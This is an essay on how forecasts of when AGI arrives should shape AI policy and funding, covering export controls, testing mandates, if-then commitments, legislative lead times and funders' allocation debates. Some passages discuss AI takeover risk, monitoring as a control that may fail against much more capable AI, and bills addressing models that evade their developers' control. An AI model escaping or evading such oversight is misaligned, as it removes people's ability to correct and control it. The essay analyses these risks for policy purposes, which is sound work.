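- Security at AI companies could become so strict that it makes working there miserable. With a long wait ahead, this would slow progress, and companies might abandon the rules once they found them too onerous.
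- Governments could require third-party testing before release. Clark thought this would be extremely costly and could provoke a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.
- People could loudly publicise, or even demonstrate, particular misuses of AI. If the harm didn't materialise, officials would be less likely to listen next time, and the publicity might give someone the idea.

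Clark was at least as worried that his safe list was too weak, and he said there were no obvious answers, so this was not an argument against regulation.

Testing and security appear on both of Clark's lists. He considered it safe to build up outside testing, which companies were then using voluntarily, but saw compulsory testing as a bet on short timelines. So "independent audits" can be robust or date-dependent, depending on how strict they are. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that by December 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a five-part plan for AI legislation. Anthropic's leaders had become readier to ask for burdensome measures as the expected date approached, as one would expect from Clark's reasoning.

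Agreement has not led quickly to legislation either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and safe harbours. That autumn, technology leaders signed a White House accord on AI safety, which also called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, describes the accord as only "morally binding". If disagreement about dates had been the main obstacle to these measures, the joint essay should have helped more than it did. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the lack of action on the federal government, which they say has become bad at ordinary policymaking.

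### What people expected in 2022

Late in 2022, two writers on the Effective Altruism Forum answered Brundage by comparing strategies for AGI arriving before 2030 with strategies for AGI arriving later. In the earlier case, they expected one of fewer than 15 existing companies to build AGI. They thought national governments would do little good, because strong measures would need a major shift in public opinion, which would probably take more than seven years. They therefore recommended working directly with the companies. They also leaned against publicising the risks, in case this prompted governments to join the race.

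If AGI came after 2030, they expected some governments, and perhaps more than 50 companies, to be in the race, and they thought China was more likely to lead. In that case, they favoured working with national governments and building ties with Chinese researchers.

The expectation about companies has held up well. Firms that existed in 2022 still make the leading models, although the writers left Anthropic off their list of likely winners. They were less accurate about politics. By October 2026 the White House had its accord, Congress was holding hearings, and Mowshowitz was describing continued shifts in public opinion. This happened while forecast timelines were getting shorter, which is when the two writers had expected national policy to matter least. One reader had objected at the time that governments would be central as soon as anyone got near advanced AI.

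The writers may still prove right that governments won't do much to reduce the worst risks, since a morally binding accord is a weak measure. But they assumed that politics would move at its usual speed however fast AI moved. Rapid progress leaves governments fewer years to act but gives politicians more reasons to act each year, so the number of years left is a poor guide to what governments will be able to do.

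### Chip export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ord uses this policy as an example of one that can help if AI comes early and backfire if it comes late. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will have had little time to replace the chips it can't buy. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, with a strong incentive to do so. According to Ord in Forethought, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

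The 2022 comparison had made nearly the same point, predicting that the controls would make it harder for China to catch up but would also make China try harder. In October 2026 Mowshowitz was asking why the US was letting the Chinese company Tencent lease 100,000 chips, so Chinese demand for chips that America could withhold was evidently still large. But evidence from the first four years can't settle whether the policy will eventually backfire, because demand would probably still be large at this stage either way. China was trying to build its own chip supply chain anyway, so Ord's argument depends on how much the controls have added to that effort.

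Kapoor and Narayanan object to export controls for a different reason, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. They think the controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In 2025 they listed export controls among the restrictive policies governments should reject, but by May 2026 they were calling them a modest step about which reasonable people can disagree, since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods.

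### Restricting models or preparing for them

Governments can try to limit who has powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, or prepare society to cope once many people have it, which they call resilience. Nonproliferation includes requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Resilience includes early-warning systems, reporting of AI accidents, better software security and more technical expertise in government.

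Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, which they sort into four groups in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They call three groups "no regret" because these policies should help whatever happens with AI. The fourth includes releasing open models, promoting competition and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

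Changing course on open models is hard because even if a government forbids new releases, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the two sides can compromise here. Defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, which they think would worsen the dangers they consider more likely, such as inequality and the abuse of power.

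Their case against restrictions is partly practical. The methods for building capable AI are widely known, costs keep falling, and a defence that relies on a single barrier fails completely when someone gets past it. They point out that for years anyone could download software tools that were far better than people at finding certain security flaws, and that defenders used these tools to make their systems safer. They concede that earlier transitions were painful, when 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk now.

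They conclude that if restrictions gain only a few months, building resilience is more urgent. The value of a few months depends on what people do with them and how fast AI is advancing. In early December 2026, after new advances in cryptography, the US government and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft called for a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz warned that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. When defenders are rushing to replace vulnerable systems, a delay of a few months is valuable, and restriction and resilience support each other.

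The *AI 2027* team thinks this kind of resilience will eventually stop working. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they accept that controls such as monitoring are invaluable while AI is close to human level. But they compare using these controls against a much more capable AI to relying on a good password for protection from a hostile intelligence service. They would rather avoid creating a hostile AI that capable.

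One critic rejects the normal-technology view entirely but thinks its policy conclusions may be right. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that because AI is so unusual, it is especially important not to slow down defences while attackers speed up. Support from opposite premises is good evidence that defensive measures are robust. That support doesn't extend to everything Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because the same critic wants the West to keep control over the technology's direction, which is hard to combine with giving powerful models away. One of their less controversial proposals was better screening of synthetic biology orders, and by late November 2026 the US had a national policy on screening nucleic acids, according to Mowshowitz.

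### Pauses and the speed of takeoff

People who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether to delay it because, as Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence, they expect different takeoffs. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would think a delay well worth it if it gave us a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before we had to deal with that of 2200. On this view, a six-month lead in AI could also give one country weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, so it would matter enormously who got there first. Sceptics who expect AGI only to keep growth in the richest countries at around 2% a year, or to add half a percentage point, would think a pause would postpone useful products and prevent little harm.

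Two ministers could therefore both expect AGI in 2028 and reasonably disagree about a pause. More research on the date wouldn't resolve their disagreement, though research on takeoff might. But the two questions are partly linked. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect AGI later, so evidence that changes a forecaster's expected date may also change their view of a pause.

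Elmore can support a pause on any timeline, but the date can also affect her chances of getting one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an older essay, suggests that coordination is easiest while only a handful of companies lead. If so, an early arrival might allow a slower and safer takeoff, because fewer companies would have to agree. A late arrival gives campaigners more time, but they may need to persuade many more companies.

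### Regulating before the technology settles

Early rules can lock in categories that soon stop making sense. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of laws that label whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. Within one field, AI might decide who gets a job or merely convert scanned documents into text, so the risks can vary more within fields than between them. Laws that treat every decision as either fully automated or not can also discourage companies from trying new forms of human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that these are reasons for flexible regulation, not objections to regulation itself.

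The harm in waiting for the categories to settle depends on the timeline. Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that pushing a forecast of AGI by 2027 back ten years "changes the policy prescription". He thought that if AGI were only three years away, governments might need to nationalise AI companies, limit the participation of foreign researchers or ban some large models. With another decade, he thought such measures could stifle the research and cooperation needed to make AI safe. Many of his technical reasons for expecting a longer wait, such as his claim that language models can't reason, are now out of date, but his point about policy doesn't depend on them.

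A distant date isn't a good reason to do nothing. The AI Futures Project argues that some basic precautions would be worthwhile even if the crisis were 25, 50 or 200 years away. It cites antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing as problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled. These examples support starting early, but they don't help much in deciding how detailed an early law should be. Governments can introduce reporting requirements now and adapt them as AI changes. A detailed rulebook for particular uses makes more sense if there will be time to revise it.

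In the table below, "robust" means worth adopting whether advanced AI comes early or late. "Disputed" means the main disagreement is about something other than the date.

| Policy | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | Robust | Both sides of the joint essay support them, and they help to reveal which future is coming |
| Technical expertise in government | Robust | Useful on any timeline, though it takes time to build |
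| Watching for secret self-improvement | Robust | Both sides think secrecy would be dangerous, even though only one expects an intelligence explosion |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Robust for today's AI | The two sides may disagree about future systems |
| Better software security and screening of DNA orders | Robust | They also protect against attacks that don't involve AI |
| Building up outside testing | Robust | Clark counts it as "no regret" |
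| Compulsory testing before release | Date-dependent | Clark thinks it could be a costly mistake if powerful AI is far off |
| Extreme security at AI companies | Date-dependent | It protects against imminent threats but slows progress and may not last |
| Chip export controls | Date-dependent | They may hold China back at first and strengthen its chip industry later |
| Nationalising AI companies | Date-dependent | Kannegieter thinks it might be necessary only if AGI is very near |
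| Detailed rules for particular uses | Date-dependent | Waiting allows better rules, but only if there is time to wait |
| Restricting powerful models | Disputed | It may gain only months, whose value depends on how fast AI advances and how well defenders use them |
| Releasing powerful open models | Disputed | It spreads power and helps defenders, but could make a superintelligence harder to control |
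| Pausing advanced AI development | Disputed | The benefit depends mostly on how fast the world would change after AGI |

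## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A foundation can fund some work that will matter if AGI comes in 2028 and other work that will matter if it comes in 2040. To divide its money sensibly, it needs to know how likely each case is, so a forecast that gives only a single date isn't enough.

A funder also needs to know where its money would do the most good. Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Training future regulators has little leverage if AGI arrives before they finish the course, and much more if they have ten years in office first. The funder can compare scenarios by multiplying the probability of each by the leverage of effort in it.

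### A short example

Suppose a foundation gives AGI a 30% chance of coming early and a 70% chance of coming late. Suppose also that a given effort does three times as much good in the early case, because few other people are preparing for it. Multiplying probability by benefit gives the early case a weight of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the late case a weight of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The foundation should therefore spend more on preparing for early arrival, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

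The early case shouldn't get all the money, because the best projects get funded first and each further dollar does less good. If every doubling of the money spent on a scenario adds the same amount of good, the best split is proportional to the weights, 56% for the early case and 44% for the late one.

If the chance of early arrival is 20% instead, the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and the early share falls to 43%. The median date lies in the late case at both probabilities, so a foundation that planned by the median would spend nothing on early arrival.

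A small update can force a government that can fund only one programme to reverse its choice, whereas this foundation moves only 13% of its budget. Errors in the probability also do fairly little damage. If the true chance is 30% and the foundation acts on an estimate of 20%, it loses about as much as it would from a 3.5% budget cut. For a funder spending $1 billion a year, that is $35 million, which would pay for a lot of forecasting. The loss would be larger if returns diminished more slowly, because the best split would then depend more heavily on the weights.

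Individuals have less room to hedge, because they can't split a choice like whether to do a PhD by percentage. But a group can divide the work, with some people preparing for early arrival and others for late arrival.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord advises planning for the whole range of dates because, he argues, informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Anyone who held a narrow range would have to assume that many equally well-informed people are wrong. He adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad, including Kokotajlo's.

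Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Greenblatt agrees that forecasts should be broad but gives less weight to disagreement among experts. Deferring to others makes his own forecast a bit wider and its median later, but he doesn't think this matters much for what to do.

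The most likely period for AI's arrival may not deserve the most effort. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gives a 35% chance of arrival in the next term and 28% in the current one. Work aimed at the current term still takes priority if its leverage is just over 25% higher.

Ord expects many ministers to misuse this uncertainty by believing whichever credible timeline suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to resolve is no better, since only the crudest responses would be possible by then.

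He wants governments, academics and civil society to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk give it too much weight. One reader disagreed, writing that specialists put too little effort into delaying AI. The reader added that people who research problems other than alignment rarely explain how anyone would solve them in time if AGI came soon.

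Preparing for late arrival also means preparing for a different world. Ord writes in Forethought that by 2035 a financial crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, unemployment may have reached double digits, and voters may want regulation that no politician would propose now. He would therefore take more interest in plans that are politically impossible today, and be less willing to compromise his values to please the people who now run companies and governments.

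His best-known example is a book, which he estimates needs about five years to have a real impact, counting writing, publishing and finding readers. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had if there were no risk of being too late.

Whether that is enough depends on the alternative. If the book would be worth 10 with no deadline, it is worth 8 on Ord's forecast, and he should write it unless he has a quicker project worth more than 8. Someone who puts the chance of being too late at 50% would value the same book at 5 and should drop it for a quick project worth 6. Ord also acknowledges that work on AI risk is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects and can matter more than the risk of missing the deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to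 ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for both factors.

Ord also draws on his own career. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, and readers now tell him it led them to work on those risks. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. These cases show how much a slow project can achieve given enough time, but they aren't evidence that a project started now will have that time.

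### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

Greenblatt replied that most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines anyway. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. By his estimates, early arrival is likely enough to justify the attention even without high leverage.

Greenblatt also thinks work on early arrival has more leverage, because fewer people are doing it and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles this one. He finds that people think more clearly about concrete, near-term situations. He also considers early arrival more dangerous, and thinks most efforts achieve more where the danger is greater. That last premise is the weakest, because a situation can be so dangerous that nothing anyone does helps much, and he says it depends on his views about the risk and about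 which efforts work best.

Finally, Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if it comes early. If so, a researcher who prepares for AGI in 2028 loses little if it doesn't arrive that year. A reader objected that AI companies also use short timelines to justify pushing the technology forward, arguing that AGI is coming soon anyway and they had better be the ones to make it safe. That would be seriously harmful if AGI were otherwise far off. But the objection applies to speeding up AI in the name of safety, not to most of the research Greenblatt wants.

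Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill had questioned the claim about leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note published that January. They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accepted that early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control from people. Their argument is that these two facts don't settle the matter:

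1. Preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. The value of the work is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
2. That future is probably better if AGI comes around 2035 than if it comes in 2027, since a slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and more help from AI that people still control.
3. People who want to reduce the risk will have more money, more researchers and a better understanding of the problem by 2035.
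4. Some valuable work doesn't aim at preventing takeover at all. It aims at making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups. This work pays off only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely when AGI comes late.

The third premise partly undermines itself. Taylor and MacAskill cite annual growth of 10% to 25% in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the money and staff for this work. Eight years of such growth would make it two to six times as large. But during those eight years, governments and other philanthropists would probably have taken the best opportunities. Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge this, and conclude that people who can start work immediately may well be able to reduce the risk more in the 2027 case.

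To test the second premise, each of them estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together. For each probability, they assumed that there had been no AI takeover and that the dangers in the rows above it had been avoided.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
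| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding a failure to reflect on values or to bargain over them | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (product)** | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that the future is most valuable if AGI comes in 2035. Compared with 2027, Taylor puts the gain at 29% and MacAskill at 54%. An early intelligence explosion makes it easier for a few people in the United States to seize power. If the US comes to dominate, Taylor puts that risk at 22% with AGI in 2027 and 7% with AGI in 2045. A late explosion makes it more likely that China dominates, and both think this would carry about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power.

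These estimates are too rough to rely on heavily. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which cuts 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. In the 2027 case, MacAskill values the future at only about a fifth of what Taylor does, mostly because he doubts that people with good enough values will hold power. They write in Forethought that 2027 could easily have come out best had they made their estimates on a different day. They care more about the general point that a reduction in risk has to be multiplied by the value of what it saves.

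Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points if AGI came in 2027 and by 1 point if it came in 2035. Based on risk alone, the early case has twice the leverage. With Taylor's values, it has about 1.6 times the leverage, so the researcher should focus on the early case if it is at least 64% as likely as the later one.

Taylor and MacAskill advise people who can already do useful work against takeover to aim at the shorter end of a range of 2 to 10 years. They advise funders to aim nearer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well until there are enough people to use the money. With more time, funders might also be able to hire AI workers that people can safely control. For work on improving the future in other ways, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour timelines of more than 10 years.

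The disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore smaller than the titles and comments suggest. He also thinks researchers should concentrate on short timelines. The counterargument he is most sympathetic to is that much of the effort should go to improving the future, and that this work may have more leverage if AGI comes late. He doesn't accept either claim, but he is very uncertain.

The advice has become harder to apply since Taylor and MacAskill published their note in January 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which raises the probability of the early case. But someone starting work in December has about a year until the end of 2027, rather than two, so many projects that would have had high leverage in the early case can no longer finish in time.

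### Very expensive projects

In a 2022 reply to Brundage, Carl Shulman discussed projects so expensive that they could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruists. He argued that if powerful AI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, spending twice as much on such a project for the same result is justified, because the result is twice as likely to be used.

Suppose a project would be worth $10 billion if powerful AI arrived within ten years, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is $1 billion if the chance of that is 10%, and $2 billion if the chance is 20%. If the project costs $1.5 billion, it is worth funding only at the higher probability, but if it costs $10 million, it is worth funding at either. So Brundage could be right that most ordinary policy work doesn't depend on the forecast, while Shulman is right about the largest projects.

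When Brundage asked for examples, Shulman suggested funding a leading AI company, producing AI chips and spending on US politics. He said the first two could absorb tens of billions of dollars or more. He added that costly protection against pandemics, such as better protective equipment, competes with AI projects for the same money. A change in the AI forecast can therefore affect how much a funder spends on causes other than AI.

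Brundage accepted that these cases could be more sensitive to timelines than his own policy work, but less sensitive than they first appear. Funding a preferred AI company might still shape norms and public attitudes if AGI came later than expected. He thought that if such funding was a bad idea, it was more likely because it sped up the race.

### Who has changed plans

The best evidence that timelines change plans comes from organisations that announced a change and gave their reasons. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that the careers organisation would put its new effort into helping people work on AGI and do little or no research on careers in other areas. One stated reason was that AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, a view based on recent progress and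 the resources going into AI. Another was that laws and norms were not yet settled.

Brundage asked for cases in which timeline research altered plans. This is a better example than Wiblin's change of mind, because it involved a whole organisation and published forecasting work. However, the organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, so the forecasting work was not the only influence on its plans.

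Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030". 80,000 Hours then changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy after this shift of a few years, although an earlier shift in expectations, built up over five years, had helped to change its direction. It also went ahead with publishing a career guide as a traditional book, partly because the text was nearly ready.

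Funders have changed their plans too. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Emily Oehlsen, who leads this grantmaking, gave shorter timelines as the first reason for the increase. Her own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in AI, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of AI, so forecasting research may have contributed little to the increase. She also thought most of the work was worth doing even if AGI was a long way off.

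Her second reason was that a wave of new donations might be coming, and organisations needed time to grow before they could use it. This may explain much of the rise. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (August 2026), Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 funding for programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion, giving expected future donations as the main reason. That rise is steeper than the one in its AI spending, and a forecast of AGI doesn't explain it. The Transformative AI Fund also justified its urgency by the money it expected to arrive rather than by when AGI would come.

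Changes in how Coefficient Giving works are more convincing evidence. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across a range of timelines. Ord recommends this division of effort, which here occurs within one organisation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring post from spring 2026, says that as the funder's timelines shortened, it put more effort into creating organisations it thought were missing. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff for this. The staff shortage also supports Taylor and MacAskill's premise that money is hard to spend well on short notice.

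In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk answered a survey about their timelines and where they wanted resources to go. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. This fits Taylor and MacAskill's argument, but the organisers chose who to invite, and the survey asked for opinions about spending rather than measuring actual spending.

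Evidence about the wider public is weaker. Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* retells a Forbes story about a student who left MIT because she was afraid AGI might kill her before she graduated. She changed her plans because of a timeline, but one case doesn't show how common this is.

An October 2025 survey of 3,801 US students by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup found that 16% had changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. Another 47% had thought at least a fair amount about changing, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026).

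The two groups may overlap, since students who switched had presumably thought about it first. Gallup recruited the students from a panel that people choose to join, so the exact percentages may be off. The questions were about AI's effect on jobs and industries, not when AGI will arrive, so a student who leaves programming for nursing may be reacting to this year's job advertisements.

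## Whether governments can wait for signs instead of dates

A government can decide now what it will do if AI reaches a certain ability, and leave open when that will happen. Someone choosing a degree, by contrast, has to guess what the world will look like in four years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma about controlling new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but know too little about its harms to decide what to change. Later the harms are obvious, but industries depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. Brundage brought up this dilemma in 2022 while arguing that knowing dates in advance has limited value.

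Collingridge doubted that people could forecast a technology's harms well enough early on, so he concentrated on keeping technologies changeable after they have spread. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct, and to look for mistakes so that they could find them quickly and undo them without much loss. This favours small steps over one large commitment. A rule that companies must report their safety tests is correctable, because a legislature can tighten or repeal it the next year. Publishing a powerful open-weight model is not, because nobody can take back the copies.

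Much of what AI safety advocates have asked for fits this advice. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that they pushed for transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs, partly because these measures kept options open and made it easier to react quickly later. More ambitious policies were hard to design because AI's most radical effects hadn't appeared and nobody knew what form they would take.

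Governments can correct policy step by step only if they keep up with the technology. Amodei said that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in that time. A legislature that revisits its AI law every three years can't fix a mistake in time if the harm occurs within six months.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

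A trigger is an observable sign that people agree on in advance and tie to a policy response. For example, a law could require strict security for any model that testing shows can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects it in 2050 can both support that law. The person who expects it in 2050 gives up little, because if they are right, the law won't restrict anyone for decades.

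Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a given ability, and to delaying the model's release, or even its development, until those protections are ready. The developer therefore has to test for the ability regularly and start work on the protections before a test finds it.

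Anthropic acted on a commitment like this in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed its threshold, but it applied the protections because it could no longer rule this out. A company under more commercial pressure could have decided that the same ambiguous results didn't require the protections.

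Of the several kinds of sign lawmakers have tried, computing power is the easiest to measure, because a company can estimate how much it will use before training begins. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill on the most advanced AI, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A 2025 Senate bill uses the same figure (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

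But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. Under the Senate bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. Fixing a badly chosen trigger would require the slow process that triggers are supposed to avoid.

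A trigger can also be an imminent danger. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model.

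A trigger close to the harm itself should cause few false alarms, but it leaves little time to respond. A trigger based on testing for an ability that makes the harm possible gives more warning, though it will more often restrict a model that would have hurt nobody.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's November 2026 proposals for legislation would have regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. An expert agency would set the thresholds, and he suggested no values. Leaving the values open postpones part of the argument about timelines, because people who expect a fast takeoff will want much lower thresholds than people who don't.

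He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days before a new frontier model can be used to help improve its successors. The sign that starts this wait is the existence of a new frontier model, which is easier to establish than whether a model has a dangerous ability. Two weeks gives Anthropic's staff some time to examine the model, but no legislature could pass a law that quickly. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop the wait.

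State laws give some legal force to the triggers companies write. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks that include the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on regulating through such frameworks. Companies can revise a threshold without waiting for a new law, which fits Collingridge's advice, but this also means they set the standard they will have to meet.

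### The lead-time calculation

The strongest argument for forecasting is that governments are slow. Suppose a test result gives six months' notice of a danger, but the measure against it takes 18 months to put in place. If the government waits for the test result before it starts, the public will be unprotected for a year.

A government can wait for a sign and ignore forecasts if the sign gives more notice than the government needs to put its response in place. Otherwise it has to start the response before the sign appears, which means acting on a forecast, or prepare in advance so that the response takes little time once the sign appears.

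AI legislation could realistically take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this is the delay for most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from House members. If Congress passed the Act on the first day of 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then, so accepting the delay means relying on a later arrival, whether or not the drafters intended that.

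The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, limit how fast companies' models gain new abilities. That power would be most useful before AI research is fully automated. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to order an emergency halt, which is the government's least targeted power under the draft and would arrive long before most of the others.

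Existing laws have similar schedules. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) indicates that the state's legislature had passed the bill requiring them by about early June 2026.

| Measure | Approved | Starts | Lead time after approval |
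|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 12 months |
| Illinois's independent audits | By early June 2026 | 2028 | About 19 months or more |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Not yet law | 18 months after passage | 18 months |
| Testing under the 2025 Senate bill | Not yet law | Within 90 days of passage | Up to 3 months |

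These figures leave out the politics. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 a year before signing the present law. The state took almost two years from that first bill's introduction in February 2024 to put a rule in force. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. The bill still wasn't law more than four months later.

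The spread in the last column shows that lead time is partly a drafting choice. But setting an early start date doesn't provide people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate leading models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule's effect would depend on the agency's staff and tools. The proposal also relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. The Institute thought government testers might be faster, since they would have only about five leading companies to cover.

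Governments can do some of this work before any sign appears. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would make developers of advanced AI maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. If a company has already built and tested its shutdown method, the government won't have to wait for one in an emergency. The journalist Ezra Klein made a broader point to 80,000 Hours in 2023. Policy tends to stay the same for long periods and then change in a burst, he said, so people need ideas "on the shelf, not in your drawer", where others can reach them when change comes.

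Governments need a forecast to decide whether being ready is worth the money, but a rough one may be enough. To use invented numbers, suppose a standby team of inspectors costs $200 million a year, and going without it during the 12-month gap would cause $5 billion in damage. The team is worth paying for if the chance that the sign appears in a given year is above 4%. The government would need a forecaster to say only whether the chance was clearly above 4%, not whether it was 15% or 50%.

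### How much warning measurement can give

Ord doubts that governments will get any useful notice. In Forethought, he argues that the uncertainty about transformative AI is very unlikely to clear up until events are already under way.

The opposing view is that governments can monitor AI development even if they can't predict it. Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he was enthusiastic about a US executive order that made companies report on the training of powerful new models, so that officials could see what was happening and regulate as evidence of more imminent danger appeared. Brundage made a related point in 2022, that existing AI was alarming enough to justify basic measures without any argument about AGI.

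President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, about six months after Shulman's interview. A government that plans to wait for signs has to keep looking for them, but if it can easily correct a reporting rule, it can also easily cancel it.

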